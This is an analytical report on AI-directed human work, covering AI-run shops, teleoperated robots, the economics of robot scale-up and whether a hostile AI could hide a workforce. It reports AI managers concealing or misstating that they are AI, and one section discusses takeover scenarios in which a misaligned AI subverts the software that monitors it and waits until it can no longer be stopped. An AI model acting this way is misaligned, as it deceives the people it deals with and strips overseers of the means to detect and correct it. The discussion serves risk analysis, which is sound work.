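Stablecoins weaken Patel's objection about banks and paperwork. An agent can pay from a digital wallet without a bank account, though it still needs money in the wallet. People supplied the funds and the accounts in the TaskRabbit test, and did so again when AI agents started to run shops.

### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase, with a newer model and better tools for tracking customers and stock, largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly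 naive about contracts and impostors.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses whose AI managers hired staff. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs Andon Market, a gift and book shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone. Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm.

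The agents needed the least help with recruitment. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. By August it had hired three people. According to Fortune (2026), the café's agent posted a barista job, screened the applications, held the interviews and made the offer without human help. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates.

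However, applicants could also rely on Andon Labs, which had signed the shop's lease and formally employs its staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Offering a steady job would have been much harder for an agent without a company's backing.

Luna also rejected computer science students because they had no retail experience. This made sense for a shop, but it is the opposite of the scenario in which AI makes experience unnecessary. The AI in Stockholm also relied on its workers' skills, leaving coffee-making to the baristas.

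Luna did worse at day-to-day management. It lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. According to Moneywise, it once arranged for a technician and a member of Andon Labs to be at the store early on a Sunday, when the Andon Labs member was not due to work. It also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

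Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh tomatoes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases. Here the workers, who could see the kitchen and knew how to use it, corrected the AI, whereas Shulman describes an AI that corrects an unskilled worker's mistakes.

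In August Luna fired an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. As far as Andon Labs knows, it was the first AI manager to fire anyone. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and for months it only gave the worker warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we had to remind her to act". Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

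*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, claims that Luna placed orders and changed schedules without human approval. This may be true of routine decisions. But an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that his AI supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. He was more worried that the shop was making no money. By August it had still not made a profit. Andon Labs says it never expected one, and a new shop run by a person might not have made one either. The café had taken in more than $5,700 by May but had less than $5,000 of its funds left, according to AP (2026).

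Better memory could prevent some of these failures, and newer models may already do so, but it would not help when the manager is unreachable. Customers at Andon Market buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. When two psychiatry researchers from a Boston hospital went there in June to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee there was not authorized to take any payment. The researchers spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

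## Remote robot operators as a step toward autonomous robots

Andon Labs' AI managers hired people because the shop needed someone there to do physical work. Other companies have tried the reverse, teleoperation, in which a robot is on site and a person elsewhere supplies the judgment its software lacks. Teleoperation can provide labor in places where too few people live or where immigration law keeps foreign workers out. It also produces recordings of skilled movement, which companies can use to train the robot to work alone.

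### Working through a robot's body

NEO is a humanoid robot for homes, made by the Californian company 1X. When it cannot do a chore, its owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes control. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. In an early demonstration for journalists, with a person controlling all its movements, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The operator could surely fold a shirt much faster by hand, so people evidently lose a lot of their skill when they work through a robot like this one.

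One likely reason is that most operators can see what the robot is holding but cannot feel it. People with numb fingertips can still pick things up by watching their hands, but they grip too hard and fumble quick movements. Operators face much the same problem, as did the dispatchers who could not feel how hard a caller was pressing on a patient's chest.

Delay is another problem, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about this in February 2026. Waymo replied that its median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. If the delay is the same in both directions, an operator in the Philippines would see the effect of a command about half a second after giving it. A car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly seven meters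 in that time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Waymo leaves the fast decisions to the car. Its remote agents answer questions from the software or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to follow the suggestion. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar system and said that its remote staff cannot steer or brake. Tesla lets its operators drive a car themselves as a last resort, but at no more than 10 miles an hour.

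A car that can wait for advice is less sensitive to delay, but the advice still has to be correct. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had said that its cars can reject bad suggestions, but the car did not reject this one.

Teleoperation also tests the hardware. If a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough and only the software is missing. If a skilled person still fails after plenty of practice, more training data will not help much until someone improves the hands, the sensors or the connection.

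### How many robots one person can cover

An operator who controls every movement can run only one robot at a time. The savings come when the robot works alone most of the time and asks for help with exceptions. If a robot needs help for a fraction $f$ of its time, one operator can cover at most

$$n = \frac{1}{f}$$

robots. At 4 percent, the limit is 25. To reach it, though, the operator would have to be busy every minute, with each request arriving just as the last one ended.

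Real requests overlap, so robots have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that they take an average of one minute to handle, and that each robot would need help 4 percent of the time if it never had to wait.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
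| 10 | 39% | 0.5 minutes |
| 15 | 58% | 1.0 minutes |
| 20 | 74% | 1.9 minutes |
| 25 | 88% | 3.5 minutes |

With 25 robots, about three are waiting for help at any moment and only 21 are working. A shop can tolerate a three-minute wait if a can has fallen over, but not if a robot is holding a hot pan.

Robots wait less time for help when many operators share one queue, as Waymo's agents do, because any free operator can take the next request. Sharing helps less when many robots need help at once, such as when a power cut puts out traffic lights across a city.

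### Tokyo's shelves, stocked from Manila

Since 2022 the Japanese company Telexistence has put robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. About 60 people in a Manila office monitor the robots around the clock, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a VR headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

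The operators earn between $250 and $315 a month and step in about 4 percent of the time, according to Slashdot's summary of the same report. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* compares this pay with a Japanese minimum wage of nearly $2,400 a month, which looks far too high. Full-time work at the minimum wage pays about $1,300 a month, assuming roughly 1,100 yen an hour and 150 yen to the dollar. That is still at least four times what the operators earn. Sixty operators at $300 a month cost $18,000 a month in wages, or about $60 per store.

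Holistic News also reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots. That is twice the limit of 25 that follows from a 4 percent intervention rate. Both figures could be right if the robots stand idle for half the day, or if the supervising operator passes problems to colleagues. But 50 is probably not the usual number. If each store has one robot, 60 operators working at the same time would have five robots each. If they worked in three equal shifts, each would have 15.

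In 2024 NVIDIA, which supplies technology for the robots, put their success rate at more than 98 percent of drinks. This is compatible with the robots needing help 4 percent of the time, because a small share of failed drinks can take up a larger share of the day. A busy store restocks about 1,000 drinks a day, so a 2 percent failure rate would mean 20 failures. If each took three minutes to fix, an operator would spend an hour a day on that store, or about 4 percent of 24 hours.

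### Homes and taxis

NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, according to The Robot Report. 1X planned to deliver the first robots during 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not said which chores NEO would do on its own and which would need a person.

NEO's $499 monthly rent can pay for only a little human help. If an American operator cost 1X an illustrative $20 an hour, the entire rent would pay for about 25 hours a month, or less than an hour a day. An hour is enough to fold 30 garments at two minutes each. 1X will therefore have to make NEO fairly independent, ration the sessions, or hire cheaper operators abroad. A commentary in The Robot Report recommends building the business around human operators, with robots in homes, hotels and care facilities and "remote maids" miles away.

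Customers would have to accept a stranger looking around their home. Lights on NEO's head change color while a person is in control. Owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, though it then cannot clean them. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania notes that letters on the table would still be visible.

Robotaxis are further along, with about 8,000 in commercial use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. In February 2026 Waymo had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. That is about 43 cars per agent, but some cars are always parked. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, so if the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, each agent on duty had about 23 moving cars to look after.

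All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get human help, but Waymo's staffing can be used to estimate an upper limit. Even if its agents were always busy, they could have attended to moving cars for at most about 4.4 percent of the cars' driving time, or just under 6 percent if the cars averaged 20 miles an hour. The true share must be lower, because agents also check parked cars for mess and need some spare capacity for busy periods. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

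Intervention counts can mislead in either direction. Markey's original letter cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly spoke in 2021 of stepping in around 30 times a day, while the company had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles the year before. Markey's office calls the reason for the gap unclear. The operator and the company may have been counting different things.

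Employing remote operators abroad also carries political risk. In his report, Markey objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driver's licenses rather than American ones. None of the other six companies uses staff abroad. In August 2026 the trucking company Bot Auto promised to use only assistants based in the United States, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*. The company argued that police at a crash need to reach someone who knows the local rules.

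Vehicles with remote agents still need people nearby. Salvador describes a 2024 study in which Leah Kaplan and two co-authors modeled the change from ordinary taxis to robotaxis and estimated that 57 to 76 percent of frontline jobs would disappear. Much of the remaining work is cleaning, maintenance and going out to cars in trouble. Someone in Manila can tell a car how to get around a parked truck but cannot do this physical work. AI-directed workers would have to do jobs of this kind.

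### Selling the movement itself

Teleoperation also produces data for training autonomous robots. While a person controls a robot, a computer can record the camera images and the person's command at each moment. Engineers then train a model to give similar commands in response to similar images. Telexistence describes its restocking robots as a large-scale platform for collecting such data, which it plans to use to develop humanoids for Seven-Eleven Japan, a chain with more than 20,000 stores. The operators in Manila are therefore helping to train the software that will replace them. 1X also uses data from remotely operated sessions in people's homes to improve NEO, although owners can refuse to share it.

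Sholto Douglas cited the lack of these records when he explained why robotics lags behind programming. The records also get around the problem of tacit knowledge, because a robot's software can learn a movement from recordings without anyone having to describe it. Engineers can then copy the trained software to every robot of the same kind.

Companies also collect video of people's own hands, which requires no robot. The Straits Times' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes a housewife in Chennai who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She earns 250 rupees, just over $3, per hour of video. She sends the video through an app to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States. The app blares "hands not detected" when her hands leave the picture.

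Objectways also runs a studio with fake apartments. One worker there, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, folds a towel on nearly every part of a bed. She makes around 90 videos a day of about four minutes each, or about six hours of folding.

Shoba Kirubakaran was packing aprons in a textile factory in Karur when men handed out cameras for the third time. Nobody told her that the recordings were for training robots until the reporter did, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). She has worked there for ten years and earns $90 a month for working six days a week, or about 40 cents an hour. The $3 an hour for slicing mangoes is very good pay by comparison, which helps to explain why people agree to do it.

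Rates seem to vary widely. BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, a very short summary of a BBC report, says that hundreds of thousands of people in India are paid to make such recordings. It says they earn $5 to $10 for eight to ten hours of recorded work, or at most $1.25 an hour. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that Chinese companies are recruiting large numbers of people for the same purpose.

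Video from a head camera is cheap but incomplete. Paying workers $3 an hour for 10,000 hours of video would cost about $30,000, the price of one and a half NEO robots. But the video does not contain the commands a robot would need, so engineers have to estimate how the hands moved and translate those movements to a gripper or hand of a different shape. The video also doesn't show how hard the person squeezed, so some workers in Dexter's *Meet the humans training robots at the ‘arm farm’* wear pressure-sensitive gloves. In the same article, the head of Micro1, another data company, says the industry is increasingly collecting data by having people control robots remotely, which records commands that a robot has carried out.

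### How fast the help could shrink

The value of all this depends on how quickly robots improve as the recordings pile up. Machine-learning systems often improve with data roughly as people do with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. As a simple model, suppose that the share of time a robot needs help is

$$f = cD^{-a},$$

where $D$ is the number of hours of training data, $c$ is a constant and $a$ sets how steeply the need for help falls. If $a$ were 0.5, a made-up value, cutting $f$ from 4 percent to 1 percent would take 16 times as much data. It would also raise the limit on robots per operator from 25 to 100.

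Robots that learn only from moments when people help them would face an additional slowdown, because the better they get, the fewer lessons they receive. A fleet of $N$ robots collects data at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = Nf = NcD^{-a}.$$

Solving this shows that $f$ falls in proportion to $t^{-a/(1+a)}$, where $t$ is the time since the fleet started. With $a$ at 0.5, a fleet of constant size that took one year to reach 4 percent would need 64 years in all to reach 1 percent. A company can avoid this slow decline by adding robots or paying people specifically to make recordings, which may be one reason for the demand in India.

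The variety of training data probably matters as much as the volume. A robot would learn little about other towels in other rooms from ten thousand videos of one towel on one bed. Objectways changes the wallpaper in its studio apartments after several thousand hours of filming, and SMARTmania explains that real homes are more useful to 1X than a factory because each one contains different things in different places. If each new home adds useful data, 1X has a good reason to sell robots that still need human help.

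The companies' figures do not show how quickly robots come to need less help from remote operators. Telexistence's robots have been working since 2022, but one published figure is based on drinks and the other on time, so they show no trend. 1X announced that NEO was starting to learn on its own with the help of a "world model", software that predicts what will happen next, but this is a company's claim about its own product. The main test will be how many remote-operator sessions NEO's owners still need after a year.

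### The shortage of bodies

Remote operators are a solution for places that have robots but lack workers. Japan can fill night shifts in its shops without changing its immigration rules, and a skilled person could work at several distant sites in one day. Remote operation avoids the transfer gap because the operator already has the skill, but operators are clumsier when they work through a robot, as NEO's were.

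Remote operation cannot make up for a lack of robots, however, because a remote operator needs a robot to control, whereas a novice with a headset can do the work in person. 1X (2026) says its new factory can make 10,000 NEOs a year and that it plans to raise this to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. Even at the higher rate, a year's production would be fewer than one robot for every hundred people in American manufacturing.

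Remote operators could still speed up the robot ramp-up indirectly. If people spend a few years doing the job of the control software that Shulman found missing, companies can sell robots that cannot yet work alone, and build up factories and suppliers in the meantime. 1X says it sold its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days.

Human operators might not be needed for long in Shulman's scenario, because it begins when AI can do nearly all remote work, and that includes controlling a robot through cameras and a headset. AI would take over some tasks early, such as advising a driverless taxi or deciding how to reach a fallen can. Quick, delicate control of a robot's hand could take longer, because it depends on fast reactions and on data that are still scarce. AI-directed workers could help supply those data, since the cameras that let an AI guide them would also record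 their hands all day, on far more varied jobs than folding a towel.

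## Whether a large AI-directed workforce could be kept secret

An AI might have to hide very little about a workforce it directs. The textile workers in Karur used their cameras in full view of the factory, but nobody had told Shoba Kirubakaran that the recordings were for training robots. An AI could conceal that the workforce exists, that an AI directs it, or what the AI wants it for. Some of these secrets would have to be kept by many more people than others.

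### Which secrets a hostile AI would need

People might work for a misaligned AI in three situations, each requiring different secrets.

| Situation | The workforce | The AI's direction | The AI's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic boom under a hostile AI | Open | Open | Hidden |
| Deal with a government | Perhaps hidden from rival states | Known to the leaders | Known only in part |
| Covert hiring | Looks like ordinary jobs | Hidden | Hidden |

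Shulman's main account is the boom. He told Patel he imagined a very large company or group of companies running the AI, probably under government supervision and perhaps with government money. A hostile AI would already have taken over the software its developers use to monitor it, so the developers would keep receiving good news while people built chip factories and robots. He said the AI would have a reason to wait, because people could still identify and destroy the limited number of giant data centers. Eventually, someone would give an order to a largely automated military and it would not obey.

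Workers would not have to keep this secret, because none of them would know it. They could talk freely about their jobs, their AI coaches and the robots they were building without revealing anything their government had not already approved.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. Shulman said that people might uncover its aims during the delay, or newer AI systems might replace it. Some systems might therefore act early, and he suggested covert hiring as one way to do so. Past secret projects are better evidence about covert hiring, and about a deal with a government, than about the boom.

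### What the Manhattan Project hid

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a huge secret workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to show that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because turnover was so high, he estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. Construction crews at Hanford, in Washington State, lost a fifth of their workers each month on average. Hundreds of thousands of people had therefore left with whatever they knew about the project before the secret came out.

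Most workers on the Manhattan Project knew very little about it. Only project officials and top scientists knew its aim, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. When Bill Wilcox asked in his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the interviewer told him only that it was secret. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

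The US government kept secret what the Manhattan Project's sites were for and how they were connected, but it could not hide the sites from people living nearby. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Americans elsewhere were astonished in August 1945 to learn of an operation comparable in size to the country's car industry.

Information leaked throughout the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarizes the project's official history, which counts more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons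 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. According to the Nuclear Museum, a wartime press report gave the name and location of a secret city and mentioned Oppenheimer as its director. The leaks did not make the bomb common knowledge, so a leak does not always expose a secret.

According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, no German or Japanese spy got into the Manhattan Project, though rumors reached both countries. The Soviet Union did much better, largely by appealing to people who sympathized with its ideology. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Security officers there listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had also inferred that a bomb program was under way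 from the fact that scientists abroad had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Keeping most workers ignorant protected the secret from the public, but not from a rival that looked for the few people who knew.

The project also had advantages that an AI hiding from governments would lack. It belonged to a government at war, which could restrict the press and turn away many applicants after background checks. The official history attributes people's silence largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. An AI that had made a deal with a government might have the same advantages.

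Shulman also mentioned the Soviet biological weapons program, which he said had something like 50,000 people. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of this workforce for well over a decade. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons, so it ran much of the program inside what looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and American officials who suspected the real cause could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

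### Estimating how long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He assumed that everyone in the group wants to keep it and that one serious leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it. When the size of the group stays the same, the chance of exposure within $t$ years is

$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\phi}, \qquad \phi = 1-(1-p)^N,$$

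where $N$ is the number of people who know the secret and $p$ is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated $p$ from three American scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each came out. His lowest estimate came from the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed. He counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which gives a $p$ of about 4.09 in a million.

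With this value and 100,000 people who know, $(1-p)^N$ is about 0.664, so $\phi$ is about 0.336. The chance of exposure in the first year is then

$$L(1) = 1 - e^{-0.336} \approx 0.29.$$

The chance reaches 50 percent after 2.1 years and 95 percent after 8.9 years.

The result depends heavily on both $N$ and $p$. Grimes's highest estimate of $p$, from misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, is about 60 times the lowest. The table gives the chance of exposure within five years, calculated with his formula.

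| People who know | With the lowest estimate of $p$ | With the highest estimate of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A project with 100,000 workers belongs in the bottom row only if all of them know the secret. If managers divide the work so that only 1,000 understand it, the second row applies. Grimes acknowledged that people without adequate knowledge of a deception should not count. Yet for the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, he counted all 411,000 people the agency employed at its peak. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) suggests that perhaps a few hundred would have had to know.

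Hagen also objects to the data. The sample cannot include secrets that were never exposed, which probably makes $p$ too high. Counting whole agencies instead of the people who knew makes it too low, and it is hard to say which error is larger. In one of the three cases, the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated but published their findings in medical journals. Insiders who had come across something they thought was wrong exposed the three scandals, and they were not conspirators themselves. Little Atoms calls the numbers of people involved complete guesswork.

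The mathematics has problems too. Grimes also modeled groups that shrink as members die, and found that the chance of exposure eventually falls. A reader's comment on the journal's website, nmrqip's *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), pointed out that this is impossible, since exposed secrets would have to become secret again. The formula for groups of constant size doesn't have this error, but because $\phi$ can never exceed 1, it gives a secret known to ten million people a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a 2021 paper with similar estimates, finds that exposure becomes more likely than not after only ten weeks for some large groups. Under the 2016 formula, reaching that point would take about 36 weeks even with an unlimited number of people.

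The Manhattan Project is a rough test of the formula. If 2,000 people knew about the bomb for three years, the lowest estimate of $p$ gives about a 2 percent chance of exposure. The American public did not find out in that time, but the Soviet government had several informants, so how well the formula did depends on whom the secret was supposed to be kept from.

Grimes also treats everyone who knows as equally likely to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's view that whether people keep a secret depends on what they would gain or lose by revealing it. Someone who learned that their employer was a hostile AI would have a strong reason to tell others, since the AI would threaten them too. A minister who had made a deal with the AI might stay silent to avoid prison.

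Hagen cites David Coady's point that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret just long enough. A hostile AI would have to hide its purpose only until robots could replace the people it depended on.

Grimes's formula covers leaks by people who know a secret but leaves out discovery by outsiders. In Shulman's boom, nobody knows the AI's purpose, so the formula gives no chance of exposure, however long the build-up takes. Researchers might still find evidence of the AI's aims in its behavior or its internal workings. Shulman thought they might notice statistical patterns in messages between AI systems, but he warned that the tools for examining an AI run on computers it may have compromised.

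### North Korean IT workers

In the covert-hiring case, the workers do not know who employs them. North Korea's government has instead deceived employers, by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. It takes most of the workers' pay. American agencies said in 2022 that there were thousands of these workers.

In one scheme, Christina Chapman kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the people using them remotely would appear to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme involved jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. It ran for about three years before investigators searched her house and found more than 90 laptops. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

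Each company saw only its own employee, who may have done the job well enough to avoid complaints. The fraud still left tax records, because employers reported the wages under the names of real Americans, some of whom then appeared to owe tax on money they had never earned. In 2024, the security company KnowBe4 hired one such worker after he passed four video interviews and a background check. It caught him soon afterward, when its software detected malware on his new laptop.

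These cases show that employment can continue for years, across hundreds of companies, while one party hides who it is. The North Korean workers did their jobs on computers and never had to meet, though the Arizona scheme still depended on a house full of laptops and a person to look after them. People who build machines, by contrast, have to gather in one place, and someone has to deliver their tools and materials.

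### What physical work leaves behind

Legal employment creates records from the first day. American employers have to report new hires to the state, withhold tax and report wages. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Workers who get no official pay slip may notice the omission when they apply for a mortgage or unemployment benefits.

A factory leaves further records before it makes anything. The owner usually needs a building permit, and often permits for emissions and wastewater. The power company has to plan for a large new connection. Suppliers know who is ordering machine tools, motors and steel, and a sudden rise in orders can cause shortages that their other customers notice.

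Anyone with access to satellite images can see a large building site. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. They could count the silos but could not tell how many would hold missiles. Similarly, satellite images of robot factories would show the buildings and the trucks but not whom the robots would eventually obey.

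Injuries are hard to avoid when many people do physical work. In the United States, an employer must report a worker's death to the safety authorities within eight hours. Hospitals, insurers and families also find out. The Manhattan Project had fatal construction accidents, and Wellerstein notes that some of the dead had not known what they were helping to build.

Workers also reveal information, sometimes without meaning to. In early 2018, people noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava showed soldiers' running routes around military bases. Workers on most secret projects are at least told not to talk, but ordinary factory workers would become curious if their company told them to say nothing about their jobs.

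Directing workers with AI creates its own evidence. The system receives hours of video from each worker and sends back instructions, and investigators may be able to obtain recordings of both. An AI could pose as a human coach to a few people, but in a factory where 1,000 people each had a coach talking to them all day, someone would eventually ask why nobody had met the coaches.

### A crew of dozens and an industry of millions

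These traces grow with the workforce. The table compares a crew of 30 with an industry of a million people over one year. The wage and accident rates are illustrative, and the turnover rate of 6.6 percent a month is that of the plant operators at Oak Ridge.

| | 30 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, at $40,000 each | $1.2 million | $40 billion |
| Injuries, at 3 per 100 workers | About 1 | 30,000 |
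| Deaths, at 3.5 per 100,000 workers | Almost certainly none | 35 |
| People who leave | About 24 | About 790,000 |

A crew of 30 looks like any other small business. Neighbors and tax officials may know about it but have no reason to investigate, and the workers may never learn that an AI is directing them. A crew that small could carry out a few important tasks for the AI, but it could not build an industry.

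Stolen money would not pay the larger workforce for long. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, the largest such theft until then. That sum would pay the crew for more than a thousand years but the million workers for only about two weeks, with nothing left for buildings or machines.

Nobody could plausibly hide a million industrial workers from the country they lived in. A government working with an AI could censor the press and withhold its own tax and accident records, as wartime and Soviet officials controlled information about their projects. It would have much less control over foreign suppliers, satellite operators and people who left the country. Rival states would probably learn that the government was building robots on a large scale, but they might mistake this for an ordinary arms program or an economic boom.

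During the boom, the authorities would already have most of these records, and none of them would look suspicious. Tax offices would have records of the wages, inspectors would approve the factories, and governments would probably welcome the growth. Shulman therefore thought the critical thing to watch was the software that controls the AI's motives and actions. People could lose control of that software without knowing it, long before there were enough robots to replace human workers.

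## Estimates of how much faster robots could be built

How soon robots could replace human workers depends on how much AI direction would raise workers' output and how quickly robots could then build more robots. Estimates of the time from a breakthrough in robotics to mass production range from a year to nearly two decades. They differ mainly in their assumptions about machinery and parts, which good instructions to workers cannot replace.

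### How much more people could produce

In his interview with Patel, Shulman supposed that hand motions make up about 10 percent of all work. If AI did the rest and office workers took manual jobs, a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labor. He also thought that raising typical workers to rich-country productivity might increase output five- or tenfold, since average income worldwide is roughly $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000.

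The 10 percent figure is a guess about the whole economy, and many manual jobs are far above it. Warehouse pickers, for example, already spend most of their time walking and handling goods. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from people who now work at desks, and few of them could do productive manual work all day.

Pay is a poor guide too, because it depends on equipment as well as skill. A laborer with a shovel moves far less earth than one with an excavator, and coaching would not close that gap. Pay also depends on the country, so a barber in a rich country earns many times what one in a poor country does for much the same haircut.

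In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar split the gain into three factors. The first is better workers. If output follows a bell curve, the studies they cite imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. They round this to two. The second is better-run firms, for which they go up only two standard deviations because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. This gives 1.7 to 3.7 times, which they put at three. The third is a larger workforce, which might double if office workers switched to manual jobs. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which they round to about ten. According to a summary of the note, Forethought expects this could happen within a few years.

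Multiplying the factors could count some of the same gain twice, since a firm may be productive partly because it has good workers. The extra labor would also have to share the existing machines. Economists often assume that when the amount of machinery stays the same, output is proportional to labor raised to the power of about two-thirds. Four times as much effective labor would then multiply output by about 2.5. The table shows the effect of these corrections.

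| Assumptions | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Forethought's factors (2 × 3 × 2) | 12 times |
| Same factors, but extra labor shares the existing machines | 7.6 times |
| The threefold gain from better firms already includes better workers | 6 times |
| Lowest values for workers and firms (1.5 × 1.7 × 2) | 5.1 times |
| Lowest value for firms, including better workers, with existing machines | 2.7 times |

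It is also uncertain whether the manual workforce would double. If 40 percent of a country's workers had manual jobs and a third of the others switched to manual work, the manual workforce would grow by half. In a country where 70 percent already did manual work, it would grow by only 43 percent even if every other worker switched. These shares are illustrative, but they suggest that the poorer countries in Shulman's scenario would gain less from workers switching to manual jobs.

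The tenfold figure could also be too low. The researcher David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume that worker productivity follows a bell curve, when the best workers may be many times better than the average. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, replied that studies of output usually find something like a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. Manheim responded that researchers tend to measure work in which nobody could be far above average. Forethought's own note cites a study that valued performance in dollars and found that workers three standard deviations above average were worth 25 times as much as the median worker.

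Whether such a gap helps the scenario depends on its cause. A mechanic who takes ten minutes to find a fault that others miss for days may well be 25 times as productive, and an AI could supply that diagnosis. But no bricklayer lays 25 times as many bricks as the average one. Manheim's objection is therefore strongest for work that is largely thinking. For physical production as a whole, a two- to sixfold gain is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

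### Turning car plants into robot plants

More productive workers still need factories to build robots in. Shulman proposed converting the car industry, which he said made over 60 million cars a year and had revenue of more than $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for the industrial robot industry. If it produced the same total weight of robots as it does of cars, he calculated, it could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times as large could make ten billion. He told Patel that in less than a year, the robots' combined output might exceed that of human arms and feet.

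Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, set out a similar calculation. He assumed 90 million cars of 1,500 kilograms each, robots of 80 kilograms, and a conversion efficiency of 50 percent:

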